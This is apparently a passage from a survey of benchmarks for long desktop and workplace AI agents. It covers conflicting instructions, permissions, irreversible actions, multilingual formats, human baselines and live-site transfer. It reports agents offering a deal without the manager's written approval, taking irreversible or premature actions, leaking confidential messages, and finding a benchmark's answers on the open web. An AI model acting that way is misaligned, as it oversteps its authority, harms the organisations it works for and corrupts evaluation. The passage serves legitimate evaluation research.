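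Existing benchmarks test work over several days, but not long tasks done on a screen. A tester could already fill this gap by stopping an OSWorld 2.0 task halfway, keeping the disk, discarding the model's context, changing one file and restarting the agent. The main choice is whether each agent resumes its own half-finished work or all agents resume the same half-finished work. Having each agent resume its own work is realistic, but every agent then faces a different second half. Giving them all the same work makes the scores comparable, but doesn't show whether an agent leaves itself useful notes. Running both versions would provide comparable scores and test the agents' notes.

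### People who disagree

In the refund task, one manager decides whether to take Harlow's replacement lamps. In a real company, the warehouse might want the lamps, the finance department might want the money, and only one of them might have the authority to choose.

Several groups now test this in conversation. According to *Org-Agent* (2026), MUSES-Bench has 304 scenarios in which two to 20 users send instructions that the agent has to accept or reject. In another 108, the agent has to find a meeting time by asking people when they are free. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) simplifies the problem by giving each user an authority level and telling the model that the higher level takes priority, whereas an employee usually has to work out whose instructions take priority. In *μ-Bench* (2026), several people share a voice call and interrupt each other, and the agent has to remember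 who asked for what and whose approval counts.

CoworkerBench goes furthest, with 100 workdays that cover 60 occupations and include 482 simulated colleagues with their own goals. The work itself is easy, but it is hard for the agent to know what it may decide, promise or share. In one task, the agent runs a television schedule and a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. The sales manager has to approve a replacement slot in writing before the agent offers it to the advertiser. GPT-6.2 Astra handled the day correctly in one of three runs and offered the slot without approval in the other two.

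Astra had the best results, solving 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% in all three runs. Averaged over eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work, 69.7% of those on dealing with the organization, and 61.3% of the organizational checks that call for discretion and fairness. When models reasoned for longer, they failed 30% fewer of the checks that require an action, but only 10% fewer of those that forbid one.

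Barres and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of four leading models had failed it during development, so the set is harder than a random sample of ordinary workdays. Astra's 50.0% is therefore not an estimate of the share of such days it would get right.

Adding simulated colleagues to long desktop tasks is technically difficult because they don't always behave as designed. CoworkerBench discards any run in which a scripted event didn't happen as written. Discarding a run costs little when the agent is answering emails, but a single attempt on OSWorld 2.0 cost $72 with Opus 4.8. Even so, a few desktop tasks with two managers who disagree and send fixed messages would be affordable now.

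### Logins, permissions and changing websites

MyPCBench never requires the agent to log in. Jang and colleagues built their own applications for it because tests on live websites avoid anything behind a login, which excludes much of what people ask an assistant to do. Real accounts contain private data, and a tester can't restore a bank account to an earlier state. Shen and colleagues built 18 applications for OS-Omni for the same reasons, and 180 of its 300 tasks use them.

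Hosted copies solve the privacy problem, but most are easier to enter than the originals. A copy could ask for a code from a phone, end a session after ten minutes, or stop a junior employee from issuing refunds above €200. An agent that reached the refund limit would have to ask someone with the right permissions and not look for a way around it. Some text-based tests already check access rights. MUSES-Bench, for example, has 216 scenarios in which the agent must give information to the people entitled to it and withhold it from everyone else.

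Testing on live websites involves a harder trade-off. *ClawBench* (2026) runs its tasks on real production sites, so nobody can repeat a run exactly, because sites change and can show different versions to different visitors. To compensate, it records each run in detail, including the agent's final submission, so that others can check the verdict later. The higher cost also limits how often its designers can repeat a run.

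Another risk of leaving the web open, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, is that an agent can find the benchmark's own instructions or answers while it works. A closed copy can block that, but on the live web the agent needs to search to do the task. A test can't be both fully live and exactly repeatable, so leaving out the live web is a compromise. A small live test that the builders rerun every few months, with dated results, seems the best supplement to a large hosted one.

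### Actions that nobody can take back

Almost every test in the table discards the machine at the end, so a wrong payment at most lowers the agent's score. *ShellBench* (2026) reviews seven benchmarks of professional work and finds a safety component in only one, AutomationBench.

Grading only the final state can also miss harm done along the way. *AutomationBench* (2026) does not grade how the agent reached the result. If an agent marks the wrong deal as won and then changes it back, the final record is correct, but in a real company the first change might have triggered an invoice to the customer.

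ClawMark has 55 "red-line" checks for actions an agent must never take, such as making an irreversible change or a premature decision. In the fire claim, the agent must not approve or reject anything before the fire department's final report arrives. These checks have a high weight but count toward the same score as the others, so the partial score alone doesn't show whether an agent failed one. CoworkerBench judges the message the agent sent. In one of the two failed television runs, the agent tried to withdraw its offer but still failed the check because the advertiser had already read it.

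LegacyWorld (Reintjes et al.) lets agents stop and report that the screen isn't what they expected. Most tests give no credit for this, so they favor agents that continue anyway.

Hosted services could close most of this gap with little extra work. The server already receives every action, so it can log each email, payment and deletion with the time and the information the agent had seen by then. The grader could then penalize a payment made before the manager's reply, even if the amount turned out to be right.

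### Languages other than English

Benchmarks for other languages exist, but the main results of the ten tests in the table aren't broken down by language. OS-Omni lists a predecessor, macOSWorld, whose title describes it as multilingual. According to DeskCraft's comparison of benchmarks, macOSWorld has 202 tasks on Apple computers.

Language matters more when a fact has to move between applications, because a different number or date format can change its value. A German supplier might write the caterer's corrected total as "1.610,00 €". A spreadsheet with English settings may treat that as text, and an agent that removes ",00 €" and keeps "1.610" has entered one euro and 61 cents. Dates can change too, since 04/05 is in April in some countries and in May in others.

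The simulated user may itself introduce bias. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which gives the same task to users with different profiles, cites evidence that tests with simulated users can misestimate how well agents perform for speakers of some dialects.

Translating a task requires changing its files, application settings and evaluator as well as its instruction. This work is tedious but not scientifically difficult. Testing agents on twenty existing tasks, each in an English and a German version with the same correct result, would show whether the problem is large enough to justify adapting more.

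### People in the agent's place

A score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do under the same conditions. Two tests in the table come close to providing this comparison, but for work without a user. In OS-Omni, people with basic computer skills who were new to the tasks completed 77.3% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5%, although the leading models beat the people on Linux. In OmegaUse-OfficeVal, people scored 27.8 out of 100 and the best of five Chinese models scored 17.9. The people's low score indicates that the grading is strict.

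Nobody in either study could ask questions. When agents can ask questions, a human baseline also shows how many a competent person asks. Without that number, a tester can't easily tell whether three questions about a refund are too many.

CoworkerBench includes a human baseline for its simulated offices, from 54 professionals who did the same workdays as the agents, with the same colleagues and checks. The average agent did better than the professionals on everything except discretion, where the two were about level. So an agent that fails to keep a confidence isn't necessarily doing worse than a human employee would.

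Paying a person to take part in a benchmark can cost less than running the model, although cost is the usual reason for leaving people out. At the median of 1.6 hours per task, one person would need about 173 hours for all 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which is about $6,900 at $40 an hour. One full run of Opus 4.8 at launch cost about $7,800. Finding people who know both 3D modeling and expense claims would be harder, but a tester could start with the office tasks.

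### From hosted copies to real services

Before giving an agent a real inbox, a person needs to know whether an agent that does well on MailHub will also do well on Gmail. The direct test would be to run the same agents on the same tasks on both. No such comparison seems to have been published for long desktop work.

The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which studies how shops cope with AI agents, notes that later tests on live websites found far lower completion rates than earlier results had suggested. But the tasks differed, and the site itself can cause a failure. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, claims there is a large gap between tests of agents and real work, but its introduction supports this only with citations, not new measurements.

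Blocking alone could change the ranking of two agents, with no change in either agent's ability. Suppose Agent A completes 60% of tasks on hosted copies and Agent B completes 45%. If real sites block A in 30% of its attempts and B in only 5%, and blocking is unrelated to the task, A completes 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% on the live sites and B completes 0.45 × 0.95, or about 43%. To separate failures caused by blocking from failures caused by lack of ability, a person could attempt the same task on the same site on the same day.

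*WebForge* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by generating websites from real images, product data and page designs, and by adding the pop-ups, cookie notices and delays that clean copies lack. This gives good reason to expect its scores to transfer better, but that still has to be measured on real sites.

Hosted tests also use tasks that someone has already filtered. Jang and colleagues read 2,749 posted requests and ended up with 184 tasks after dropping duplicates, requests that no simulated machine could handle and requests for applications they didn't have. OmegaUse-OfficeVal kept 100 of 1,715 proposals. Even if a test copied Gmail perfectly, its score would reflect only performance on the filtered tasks, which are probably clearer and easier to check than the rest.

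How well a score predicts real work may also depend on the kind of work. CoworkerBench compared its results with a broad index of model capability from Epoch AI. Models' scores on the index correlated strongly with their results on most of the checks (0.87), but only weakly with how well they kept confidences (0.30). The second figure is imprecise because the comparison included only eleven models. If it holds up, a company could use general scores to guess whether an agent will fill in the refund sheet correctly, but it would have to test separately whether the agent will forward the finance director's private message to Harlow.
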